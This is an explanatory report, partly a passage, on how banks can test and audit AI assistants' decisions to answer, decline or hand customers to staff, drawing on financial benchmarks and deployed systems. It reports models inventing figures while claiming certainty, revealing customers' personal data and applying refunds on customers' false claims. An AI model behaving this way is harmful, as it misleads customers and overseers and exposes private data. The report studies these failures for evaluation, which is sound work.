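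For eight open models, the researchers also checked whether the explanation identified the missing premise. In English, the finance models XuanYuan3-70B and Fin-R1 chose "none of the above" at similar rates (84.7% and 84.5%), but XuanYuan3-70B identified what was missing in only 8.4% of cases, compared with 42.5% for Fin-R1. An assistant has to identify the missing fact before it can ask the customer for it, so a bank should grade the assistant's question as well as whether it declines.

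### Missing numbers and missing documents

*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,000 financial questions after removing the relevant numbers from the accompanying text and tables. Each model could give a number or reply "None", and also had to state whether it was certain. Although none of the questions could still be answered, the models gave a number for 18% (Qwen3-235B) to 39% (Llama 4 Maverick) of them.

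The model's stated certainty was little help in catching these errors. GPT-4.1 invented answers to 31.6% of all questions but called itself uncertain on only 1.3% of all questions. A bank that blocked every answer marked "uncertain" would still have released invented answers to 30.3% of the questions.

A model that always replied "None" would get a perfect score on these 1,000 questions, so a bank cannot use them alone to choose a model. In a separate part of FinTrust, eight models scored between 5.6 and 5.9 out of 6 on answerable questions and between 3.1 and 4.5 on unanswerable ones. A language model graded the answers to the two kinds of question under different instructions, so the gap between the scores is approximate.

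FinTrust also tests requests that a model has no authority to answer. Hu and colleagues gave the models invented personal data, such as bank account details and US Social Security numbers, and asked for specific items. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often, while the three finance models almost never refused to reveal the data. Hinting at privacy in the instructions seemed to work better than mentioning it explicitly. A bank should therefore test its privacy instructions and not assume that a model trained for finance will protect customers' data.

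Often the bank's documents contain the answer but the search tool does not find it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, wrote 7,500 questions about US company filings, some of which compare companies or follow one company over several years. They told the model that generated the comparison questions to use only topics that both companies had disclosed information about. A model given the right passages should therefore never need to decline these questions.

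When a search tool chose the passages, however, it often failed to retrieve the evidence needed to answer. Jiang and colleagues put the rate of missing evidence at 75.4% for company comparisons. Declining would often have been the right response, but Fin-RATE grades every reply as correct, partial, incorrect or a failure, with no label for a justified decline.

The more dangerous model can therefore get the higher accuracy score. With one search method, GPT-5 got 30 of 500 comparisons right and 368 wrong. DeepSeek-V3 got none fully right and 8 wrong, and gave 4 partial answers. Its other 488 replies were classed as failures, which include empty, irrelevant and off-topic replies. If most of those were in effect declines, a bank for which errors are costly would prefer DeepSeek-V3 despite its lower accuracy.

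FinAbstain, a proposed benchmark for declining to answer financial questions, should not influence a bank's decision, because its published results are simulated and don't measure how any real model behaves.

### Handing over in a simulated bank

In an exam-style test, the model only has to choose an answer, but a bank's assistant may also need to search policies, ask questions and change accounts. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents and 97 customer tasks, such as replacing lost cards and disputing payments. Another language model plays the customer. The assistant passes a task if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

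GPT-5.2 had the best result, at 25.5%. No assistant completed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. Even with every necessary document supplied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed only 39.7%, so better search alone would not have solved the problem.

Only two of the 97 tasks check that the assistant does not invent information missing from the documents. In other tasks, the request leaves out information the assistant needs. In one, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many assistants assumed the customer meant credit cards. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions like this one.

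Another 4% or so came from assistants believing the customer too readily. In one task, the system shows that a payment dispute is still under review, but the customer says the bank has approved it and asks for the money. Many assistants applied the credit without checking. A bank can add similar false claims to its own test, because an assistant that handles honest customers well may still fail on these.

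The simulated bank also has rules for transferring customers to a person. An assistant should offer a transfer only when it cannot resolve the problem itself, and should ask the customer first. If a customer asks for a person when the assistant can handle the request, it should try to help and transfer only after the fourth time they ask. Policies for particular situations can override this.

A real bank should be wary of copying the four-request rule, which could trap customers in the "doom loops" that the CFPB described. The pass rate also does not measure how well an assistant hands customers over to a human. An assistant fails the task whether it gives up too early or makes the wrong change, although the wrong change may cost the customer money.

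### What these results say about current models

None of these financial tests includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026. Filing-Evidence is recent but tested small models. FinTrust used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1, and RealFin included the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which led the retrieval test in Fin-RATE and the simulated bank. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would perform at a bank today. The types of error are more useful, because a bank can test for them directly.

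The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a broader test, AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 factual questions in fields that include business and law. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a decline earns none, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Those scores are a year old, so a bank should check the current ones before choosing a model.

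Artificial Analysis's rule deducts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a threshold of 50%, far below the 97% worked out earlier for a bank whose wrong answers cost $400 each. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, while another gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50. Both score 40 under this rule. With the nine-point penalty that suits a 90% threshold, the first scores −120 and the second scores zero.

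A bank should therefore look for the separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and declines, and apply its own penalty. The questions also test what a model knows without documents, while a bank's assistant usually has documents to read. The score can help narrow the choice of models, but it cannot replace a test on the bank's own requests.

### A test plan

The bank can start with real requests that have known answers, and write several versions of each. If only one fact changes between versions, a difference in the replies is more likely to come from that fact than from the wording. The table shows versions of this kind for the early repayment charge.

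| Request type | Test case | Correct behaviour | Measures to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | The offer sets the charge at 1% of the original loan. | Give the right figure | Coverage, selective risk with its upper bound, severe errors and unnecessary declines |
| Unanswerable | The offer does not specify which balance the 1% applies to. | Decline and pass the case to the mortgage team | Share declined, share that reached the right team and share answered anyway |
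| Under-specified | The customer has two mortgages and does not say which. | Ask which mortgage | Share that asked for the right fact, share answered on an assumption and accuracy once the customer replies |
| Unauthorised | Someone who is not on the mortgage asks for the figure. | Decline without revealing anything about the account | Share that disclosed anything, including over several messages |

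The answerable cases should include tables with several periods and figures in different units, since misread units and columns caused most of the confident errors in Filing-Evidence. The unanswerable cases should contain a tempting wrong figure, such as last year's charge. If the bank removes every number, as in FinTrust, the gap may be too easy for the assistant to detect.

For questions about suspicious activity reports, the bank should run each case twice, once with a report on file and once without, and compare the wording and response times of the answers. It should also hide payment disputes, complaints and signs of hardship in some requests of every type, and report how many the assistant failed to pass on.

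The bank should test the whole system, including the search tool, documents and checks it will use for customers' requests. It should run some of the questions again with the correct documents supplied. If the assistant answers correctly only in the second run, the problem is in the search. The bank should also repeat each request several times to see whether the assistant is consistent about declining or answering it.

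The sample sizes worked out earlier apply to each type of request separately, so the bank needs to test 299 unauthorised requests and find no disclosures to show that the disclosure rate for such requests is below 1%.

A test set usually contains a much larger share of unanswerable and under-specified requests than the bank's real requests do, so the bank should adjust the results to match its real mix. Suppose it expects 10,000 requests, and the assistant answers 80% of the answerable ones.

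| Request type | Expected requests | Share given a bad answer in the test | Expected bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 9,000 | 0.8% | 72 |
| Unanswerable | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Under-specified | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Unauthorised | 100 | 2% | 2 |

On answerable requests alone, the assistant gives 7,200 answers and gets 72 wrong, a selective risk of 1.0%, which would meet a 2% ceiling. When unanswerable and under-specified requests are included, 202 of 7,330 answers are bad, and selective risk rises to 2.8%. This counts every answer to an under-specified request as bad, even if the assistant correctly guesses which mortgage the customer meant.

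The bank should report the two unauthorised disclosures separately, because a low average error rate does not make them acceptable. It should also set a pass mark for each type of request before it sees the results. Otherwise, an assistant that rarely asks which mortgage a customer means could pass because it answers complete questions well.

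## What financial firms have reported from live systems

A few banks have published figures from assistants that serve real customers or staff, but none reports both how often the assistant declines and how often its answers are wrong. The fullest accounts come from Ryt Bank in Malaysia, Nubank in Latin America and NatWest in the UK. They describe when the assistant stops and where the customer goes next, but their figures are less useful because some come from simulated customers and others count customers who did not reach a member of staff, whether or not they got a correct answer.

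### Payments by chat at Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank's customers transfer money, pay bills and ask questions by typing to an assistant. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Done Right*, report more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. The assistant can decline at four points:

1. A guardrail blocks harmful requests and requests for other people's data.
2. A classifier works out what the customer wants, and asks if the message is unclear.
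3. A payment component looks for the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference, and asks for anything missing or invalid.
4. A question-answering component searches the bank's help texts. If it is unsure, it gives a polite fallback message and suggests the app or the help centre.

At the fourth point the customer has to contact the help centre and start again, so the assistant has declined without a handover.

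Chua and colleagues also print the instructions for the question-answering component, two of which can conflict. One forbids any information that is not in the help texts, while another allows the model to answer general financial questions from common knowledge. If a customer asks whether paying off a loan early costs anything, the model could treat this as a question about Ryt's own loans and decline, or as a general question and answer it. A bank that wants a predictable decline rate should specify in the instructions how to handle such cases.

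Ryt is the only one of these banks to publish both an error rate from live use and the limits it set. It allows hallucinations in at most 0.5% of high-stakes cases, such as transfers, and at most 2% of harmless ones, such as general questions. In its production logs, hallucinations appeared in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mainly in answers to general questions.

The 1.5% figure does not establish that the bank met its 2% ceiling, because the figure seems to cover all kinds of request. Suppose the logs held 10,000 cases with 140 hallucinations, or 1.4%. If 120 of those hallucinations came from 2,000 general questions, the rate for general questions would be 6%, three times the ceiling, and the rate for the other 8,000 cases would be 0.25%. Chua and colleagues do not give the split or the number of cases, or explain how the bank found the hallucinations.

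As an extra safeguard on payments, the assistant shows a summary of each transfer, which the customer must approve, edit or decline. Malaysian rules also require a second form of authentication for transfers above 250 ringgit. A customer who asked to send 200 ringgit to Mike can see if the summary has the wrong amount. A customer who asks about a fee has nothing to compare the answer with, and most of the assistant's errors are in answers of this kind.

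The rest of the evidence comes from 2,000 test conversations, which a language model drafted and experts corrected. The researchers compared five models on these conversations but published the results as scores scaled from 0 to 1, which can't be converted into error rates.

### Nubank's support agents

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has deployed five AI support agents. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report that an agent transfers a customer to staff in three cases: the request falls outside its routines, it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its proposed reply. Staff receive the whole conversation, so the customer should not have to repeat it. Later versions of the card-delivery agent also watch for frustration and transfer the customer early. The researchers do not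 explain how an agent measures its confidence or how low it must be to trigger a transfer.

The figures come from live A/B tests, in which some customers get one version of the agent and others get another. Nubank tried ten versions of the card-delivery agent, starting each at 1% of traffic. It measured the self-service rate (the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a person) and a satisfaction score from a survey straight after the conversation. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

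| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Overdue loans | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product questions | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

These are the best live evidence that any of the banks has published, because variation between weeks or seasons affects both versions alike. But they show only the change between versions. A self-service rate that rose from 30% to 59% and one that rose from 60% to 89% would both appear as +29, although the first bank would still need staff for 41% of requests and the second for 11%.

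Much of the gain for Nubank's card-delivery agent probably came from new tools. The first version could only search help texts or transfer the customer. Later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card, so the most common way of resolving a case no longer required a handover. A bank that only lowered its confidence threshold should not expect the same result. The small fall for product questions came from failed calls to the language model, which a bank should also count as declines because those customers got no answer.

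Gupta and colleagues warn that a firm can usually raise satisfaction by giving up some self-service, for example by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff. This also complicates the comparison in the last column. If staff get the harder cases, they score lower than they would on the agent's cases, so the true gap is wider than the one in the table.

To measure errors, Nubank used language models to judge the agents' conversations. After tuning, the judge that checked the agent's use of delivery data agreed with the human analysts' labels 73% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common label. If 5% of replies were bad and such a judge were 73% accurate on good and bad replies alike, it would flag about 29% of all replies, so it cannot show whether an agent meets a 2% error ceiling. It can still help to rank versions of an agent, and the versions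 with fewer flagged failures did tend to satisfy customers more.

The tests also showed a risk of changing models. When Nubank moved the card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before replying unless its instructions required it. GPT-4.1 had done this without being instructed to. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then scored better with customers. Without a full retest, the bank could have released an agent that didn't check the data it needed to decide whether to answer.

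### NatWest's triage agent for fraud and scams

NatWest built an agent for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent asks questions, summarises the facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the case reaches the right specialist team. Labelling a case "inconclusive" amounts to declining to classify it, and the researchers do not report how often the agent did so.

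A separate component looks for customers who want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and guides them to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. This component achieved precision (the share of its handovers that were needed) and recall (the share of needed handovers that it made) above 90%. None of the main figures comes from live customers.

| Measure | Result | Source of the conversations |
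|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of classification | Up 30.6% on the old phone menus, using GPT-5 | Simulated customers, based on about 3,000 past cases |
| Accuracy of classification | Up 16.0% on the old phone menus | The bank's own experts, who tested the agent by chatting with it |
| Precision and recall of handovers | Above 90% | Prepared trigger phrases |
| Blocking manipulation and hate speech | Above 98% accurate | Prepared attacks and harmless messages |
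| Catching hallucinated replies | Above 95% accurate | Prepared pairs of good and bad replies |

In their conclusion, Atreya and colleagues summarise the last two rows as guardrail accuracy of 96% to 98%. They created the simulated customers by giving language models transcripts of real phone calls and details of the transactions. The gain was smaller when human experts talked to the agent, though they may have tested earlier versions of it. The researchers also don't report the old system's accuracy. If it was 50%, a 30.6% gain would bring accuracy to about 65% if the increase is relative, or 81% if it is in percentage points.

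Results on trigger phrases may not carry over to real conversations, where most customers do not need a handover to specialists. Suppose half the test messages should have triggered a handover, and the component achieved exactly 90% precision and 90% recall. It would then have wrongly transferred 10% of the other messages. At the same rates, in 10,000 real conversations of which 500 need a handover, it would catch 450, miss 50 and transfer 950 customers unnecessarily. The specialist team would receive 1,400 cases, about a third of them justified. Distressed customers may also express themselves less directly than the prepared phrases do, which would lower recall.

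The language model that graded conversations agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. A bank that wants to know whether its agent recognises distress will therefore need people to read the conversations.

NatWest's guardrails also block messages that are not in English. Atreya and colleagues do not describe what happens to those customers next. Someone who reports a stolen card in Polish needs a person at least as urgently as someone who writes in English, so a bank that blocks other languages should transfer those customers to staff.

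Atreya and colleagues call the agent "deployed", but customers may not have been using it yet in February 2026. NatWest Group wrote that month that new fraud support in Cora, its customer assistant, "will enable" customers to report cases in conversation, though this may be a different agent. In the same statement, the bank reported that Cora used generative AI for 21 kinds of customer request by the end of 2025, up from four, with "less need for colleague intervention". It did not publish the number of interventions.

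### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Australia's largest bank runs its retail customer service on a platform it built with Microsoft. According to Microsoft, the platform handles more than two million conversations a month, and a central component routes each one. Simple questions go to a chatbot, and questions about the bank's public information go to a model that searches the bank's public pages. Fraud disputes follow a fixed path. If a customer's language suggests vulnerability, a human specialist receives the full conversation and takes over, while an AI assistant supplies summaries and suggested replies.

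This resembles the order recommended earlier, in which fixed rules apply before any confidence score. The published results are much less informative. Two accounts, including *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), report that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end" in the messaging channel, but neither defines "resolved". The figure could include customers who stopped replying. It also excludes phone calls, and the bank's contact centre was receiving about 50,000 of those a day.

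A count of automated calls can be misleading. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced call volumes, while staff reported that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts in August.

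The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the staff. The union says management admitted it had misjudged how long the rise in calls would last. The union was a party to the dispute, and neither side published call figures, so the episode does not show that the bot gave bad answers or caused the extra calls.

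A bank should plan staffing from the number of cases that reach people. Suppose staff take 10,000 calls a week before a bot arrives. The bot handles 10% of calls, but the total rises to 12,000, so staff now take 10,800. That is 8% more than before, even though the bot is working as intended. If the calls it passes on are also the longer ones, the workload grows even more. The earlier figure of $12 per decline assumes that someone is free to take the case.

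### Assistants for staff

Banks also give assistants to their own employees. Commonwealth Bank (CommBank, 2026) announced that its Compass AI had answered more than 500,000 questions for frontline teams since July 2024, and that it retrieved information from the business bank's knowledge base three times faster than older methods. Speed and volume are weak evidence of reliability. An error rate of 1% (5,000 wrong answers in 500,000) or 10% (50,000) would fit the announcement.

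Staff can catch some of these errors before they reach a customer, but can also pass them on. If an employee distrusts an answer and asks a colleague instead, the log may still record the question as answered.

*Introducing Axlerod* (2026) describes an assistant for independent insurance agents, built with the insurer Safety. The agents still deal with customers themselves. The developers call the assistant a prototype and set out to evaluate whether such a tool is feasible and reliable, so its results belong with those from pre-release tests.

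### Why a self-service rate is not coverage

A self-service rate, often called a containment rate, is usually the share of requests that no person took over. It differs from coverage whenever a customer gets no answer and gives up. Two hypothetical assistants, each with 1,000 customers, show how much the two measures can differ. The first is the selective assistant from the opening example, and every customer it declines to answer reaches a person.

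| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 784 | 600 |
| Answered, wrong | 16 | 50 |
| Declined, customer gave up | 0 | 150 |
| Declined, staff took over | 200 | 200 |
| Self-service rate | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage | 80% | 65% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 7.7% |

Both firms could advertise that 80% of customers served themselves, but at the second firm, 200 of those 800 customers left with a wrong answer or no answer.

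Suppose the second firm hides the link for reaching a person, and half of the 200 customers who would have used it give up. The self-service rate rises to 90% and staff costs fall, but the assistant answers no more questions than before. If one of the 100 customers who gave up wanted to dispute a payment, the firm may also have broken the rules on investigating errors.

The self-service rate can also understate coverage. If 50 customers of the first assistant get a correct answer but ask a person to confirm it, self-service falls to 75% while coverage stays at 80%. The two measures have no fixed conversion, so a bank cannot use a competitor's self-service rate as a target for its own coverage.

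Satisfaction scores can partly show whether customers counted as self-served got help or gave up. Nubank's card-delivery agent raised both its self-service rate and its satisfaction score, which would be surprising if most of the additional self-served customers had given up. But customers who leave may not answer the survey, and those who believe a wrong answer may rate it highly before they discover the error, for example when a charge appears on their statement.

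*Staged Linguistic Seeding* (Yoon and Park, 2026) describes a system outside finance, an assistant for contact centres in the car and electronics industries. It either returns, word for word, one of 319 answers that people have checked, or it asks a question, abstains or hands over. Yoon and Park report that about 89% of roughly 74,000 requests were contained.

They also used rough rules to label 6,000 groups of similar questions from the live logs, and in 59% of them the right action was not to answer. That is hard to reconcile with 89% containment if "contained" means "answered correctly". Part of the difference may come from the grouping, since a common, answerable question counts once however many customers ask it. Some contained requests may also have ended when the system asked a question or abstained and the customer did not follow up.

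Yoon and Park separately measured errors on reworded questions that did have an answer. The system ranked the right answer first for 88.1% of the electronics questions and 93.0% of the car questions. The other 7% to 12% would receive the answer to a different question unless the system declined. When a language model wrote replies from the same evidence, a second model flagged 7% to 13% of them as containing unsupported claims. Fixed answers avoid that kind of error and could suit a bank's standard questions about fees, but the bank still has to measure how often the system picks the wrong answer.

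### What each firm disclosed

In this table, reviewer load means how many cases reached staff or how long they took. A dash means the accounts above give no figure.

| System | Basis of the figures | Decline rate | Error among answers | Unnecessary declines | Reviewer load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryt Bank's assistant | Live logs | — | Hallucinations in under 1.5% of cases, not split by type of request | — | — |
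| Nubank's five agents | Live A/B tests | — (self-service changed by −1.5 to +29 points) | — (changes in judged failures only) | — | — |
| NatWest's triage agent | Simulation, prepared tests and staff testers | — | — (gains over the old system only) | — (handover precision above 90% on trigger phrases) | — |
| NatWest's Cora | Company statement | — | — | — | — ("less need for colleague intervention") |
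| Commonwealth Bank's messaging | Live, May 2026 | — (84.6% "resolved" in the channel) | — | — | — |
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | Bank and union statements | — | — | — | — (union reported rising calls and overtime) |
| Commonwealth Bank's Compass AI | Company statement | — (more than 500,000 questions answered) | — | — | — |

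## Checking the model's declining after release

None of those firms published a decline rate, an error rate and a count of unnecessary declines together, but a bank can measure all three for its own assistant. It needs a full record of each request and people to grade a sample of those records.

### The audit, step by step

1. Log every request with its time, product and channel, the documents the system retrieved, the draft answer, the confidence score and the threshold in force. Record the versions of the model, prompt and document index, and the outcome: answered, asked for a fact, declined by the model, blocked by a rule or failed. For a handover, add who took the case and when they resolved it.
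2. Each month, draw separate random samples of answered and declined requests. If the assistant declines 5% of requests, a single sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 declines.
3. Remove the scores and outcomes, and mix the drafts that the system released with those it withheld.
4. Have two qualified reviewers grade each draft against the source documents, and a third settle disagreements. None of them should have built the assistant or handled the case.
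5. Report the results by product and customer group, with the number of cases behind each figure.

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 may check less carefully for a number taken from the wrong column. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed systems by their benefits and costs, cites evidence that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions.

A product with few answers needs a larger share of the sample than its share of all answers, so the bank has to weight the results. Suppose the bank grades 400 of 9,000 answers about current accounts and finds 2 wrong, then grades 600 of 1,000 answers about mortgages and finds 72 wrong. The combined error rate in the samples is 7.4%, but mortgages make up only a tenth of all answers, so the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12%, or 1.65%.

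Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on serious errors should hold for each affected group, so the bank should keep comparing groups' error rates, decline rates and waiting times after release.

A gap in decline rates between groups may widen too slowly for any one month to look alarming. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) demonstrates, on simulated data, a way to catch this called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until their total triggers an alert. A bank could tolerate a gap of 10 percentage points, allow one more for noise, and add up each month's excess over 11. If the alert comes when the total passes 10, a steady gap of 13 points adds two a month and triggers it in the sixth month.

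### What a sample of answers can show

Suppose reviewers find 12 wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000. The observed error rate is 1.2%, and a 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with it. With an observed rate p, a sample size n and z = 1.96, the calculation is:

- centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n) = 1.39%
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n) = 0.70%
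- interval = 0.69% to 2.09%

A 1% ceiling lies inside this interval, so the sample doesn't show whether the assistant meets it. With 1,000 answers, three or fewer errors would show that it does, and 17 or more would show that it doesn't. If the observed rate stayed at 1.2%, the bank would need about 9,500 graded answers to show that the assistant exceeds the ceiling.

The bank should decide in advance what to do when a sample neither shows that the error rate is below the ceiling nor proves a breach. An assistant with 12 errors in 1,000 would have failed the test before release, which required the upper bound on the error rate to be below the ceiling. If the bank now acts only on a proven breach, it will keep running a system that it would not have approved. For serious errors, it should keep the stricter pre-release standard and raise the threshold or restrict use until a larger sample shows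 whether the error rate is below the ceiling.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, each monthly sample has about a 2.5% chance of suggesting a breach, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about one in four. For minor errors, drawing a second sample is a sensible first response.

### Auditing the declined cases

Reviewers count unnecessary declines by grading the withheld drafts in the log. If the model declines before drafting, the bank can run a copy offline, give it the documents the original had that day, and instruct it to answer. The wording of that instruction should stay the same from month to month, because changing it could change the drafts.

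When a customer asks something the assistant has no authority to answer, such as whether a suspicious activity report exists, the bank shouldn't generate an answer. Reviewers need only check that the rule applied and that the customer received the standard reply.

Suppose the assistant declines 2,000 requests in a month. Reviewers grade the withheld drafts for 300 of them and find 90 that were right and permitted. That is 30% of the sample, with a Wilson interval of 25% to 35%, so about 500 to 700 of the month's declines were unnecessary. At $12 each, they cost the bank roughly $6,000 to $8,500.

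The bank may be able to withhold fewer correct drafts if the scores separate right drafts from wrong ones. If 99% of the drafts just below the threshold were right, a slightly looser threshold may be worth testing. But loosening it would release wrong drafts along with right ones if the two are mixed at every score.

Some correct drafts are lucky guesses. For example, an assistant might answer £11,925 from the ambiguous Barclays offer and happen to be right. Reviewers should mark such drafts separately, because a system that released them would also release wrong guesses. Reviewers should also check whether someone followed up each decline.

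### When the decline rate changes

A model's decline rate can rise because it receives more complex requests, even if it has not become more cautious. If it declines 5% of routine requests and 40% of complex ones, its overall decline rate rises from 12% to 19% when the share of complex requests rises from 20% to 40%.

- before: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%
- after: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%

The model treats each kind of request exactly as before, so lowering the threshold to bring the rate back to 12% would only release more doubtful answers. The bank needs more staff for complex requests, or better documents.

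The opposite case, where the model's behavior changes but the overall rate does not, is easier to miss. If the mix changes in the same way, the overall rate stays at 12%, and the model still declines 5% of routine requests, then it is declining only 22.5% of complex requests and answering many that it used to pass to staff.

To separate a change in the mix of requests from a change in how often the model declines each type, the bank can apply the current rate for each type to the old mix. If the result is 12%, the old overall rate, the mix explains the change. Otherwise the bank should be able to tell from the log whether the cause was a failed search, a blocking rule, a new threshold or a new version.

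Even within each type, the decline rate can stay the same while individual outcomes change. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. Suppose each version declines 120 of 1,000 test requests, but the new one declines 50 that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one declined. The decline rate is still 12%, but 10% of the outcomes have changed. The measure doesn't count a wrong figure that replaces a right one, because both are answers, so reviewers still have to grade the content.

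Some of these changes are random. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a study of small models, reports that the same model can decline a question in one run and answer it in another. The bank should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often the results differ before attributing changes to the update. If the two runs differ on 4% of requests, only about six of the ten percentage points are due to the update.

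### Automatic labelling of declines

The log records when a threshold or rule blocks an answer, but a model can also decline in ordinary prose. Banks may use a second model to label these replies. Suppose it recognises 90% of real declines (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 98% of real answers (its specificity). If the true decline rate is 5%, the labeller reports:

- 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

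In 1,000 replies, it labels 64 as declines, but 19 of them are answers. It also misses five real declines. The bank can correct the total with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

- true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
- (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88 = 5%

The correction does not identify which labels are wrong, so about 30% of a sample of responses labelled "declines" will still be answers. People should remove these answers before grading the sample.

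The bank also has to estimate the labeller's accuracy from replies that people have checked, and a small sample leaves that estimate very uncertain. If the 98% comes from 500 answers and ten of them were mislabelled, the true share of mislabelled answers could be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%. That alone would put the corrected decline rate between 3.2% and 6.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that allows for errors in these estimates.

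The correction can give the wrong rate after the model changes. Suppose the new version hedges more, so the labeller mistakes 4% of its answers for declines, up from 2%. The reported rate rises to 8.3%, which the old correction adjusts to 7.2%, although the true decline rate is still 5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe version of this problem when language models graded answers to biology questions. One grader scored 0.38 on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. A J of zero means the labels carry no information. Using the same correction for two such models can make the better one look worse. A bank should therefore check a fresh set of labels for every version, and have people do the labelling if J is low.

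### Errors that surface late or never

Some errors take months to surface, so a bank that waits for complaints will undercount recent errors. It can find them sooner by checking the model's answers against contracts and account records.

Some cases will still have no settled answer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sampled answers depend on contract terms that the legal team has not yet interpreted, and 12 of the other 950 are wrong. Leaving out the 50 gives an error rate of 1.3%, but the rate for the full sample could be from 1.2%, if all 50 are right, to 6.2%, if all 50 are wrong. The bank should report that range and the number of open cases, because the open cases are likely to include the hardest questions.

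The bank should group errors by the date of the answer rather than the date of the complaint, and update the results for past months as evidence arrives. When a complaint shows that an answer was wrong, the bank can search the log for everyone who received the same figure.

### Silent updates from the vendor

A vendor can change a model without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services but two in the four services on Microsoft's Azure, including one in a service running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details.

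The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the software compares their averages from two successive 24-hour periods. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot show whether a change affects the bank's answers. It also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. The method looks for prompts on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output.

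A fixed version name offers limited protection against changes in the model's behavior, because a service can change its configuration while keeping the same label (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Ordinary error alarms won't catch these changes, since the system still returns fluent replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that they take from a day to several weeks to detect, and suggests watching for shifts in reply length and in similarity to earlier replies.

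*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that block an update until it passes tests. These work when the bank chooses when to switch versions, but an unannounced update is already in use with customers by the time the bank discovers it. An alarm should therefore trigger an immediate run of a fixed set of graded requests. If the results have changed, staff should take over the affected uses until the bank has set a threshold on the new version and that threshold has passed its test.

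Keeping the old threshold after replacing a model can raise the miss rate that the threshold was meant to limit. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment in which a smaller model replaced the original. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% with a threshold set for the new model but rose to 15.4% with the old model's threshold.

### Replaying recorded requests

A bank can also test a new version on past requests. Simply resending them is unreliable because, as *Chronicle* (2026) explains, replies vary between runs and tools read data that has since changed. The bank should store what the system retrieved at the time and give the new version the same material.

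*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes this kind of replay for a customer-service agent at a financial platform. For each request, the log records how the agent classified it, which rules and help articles matched, and why the agent chose to answer, ask a question or hand the request over.

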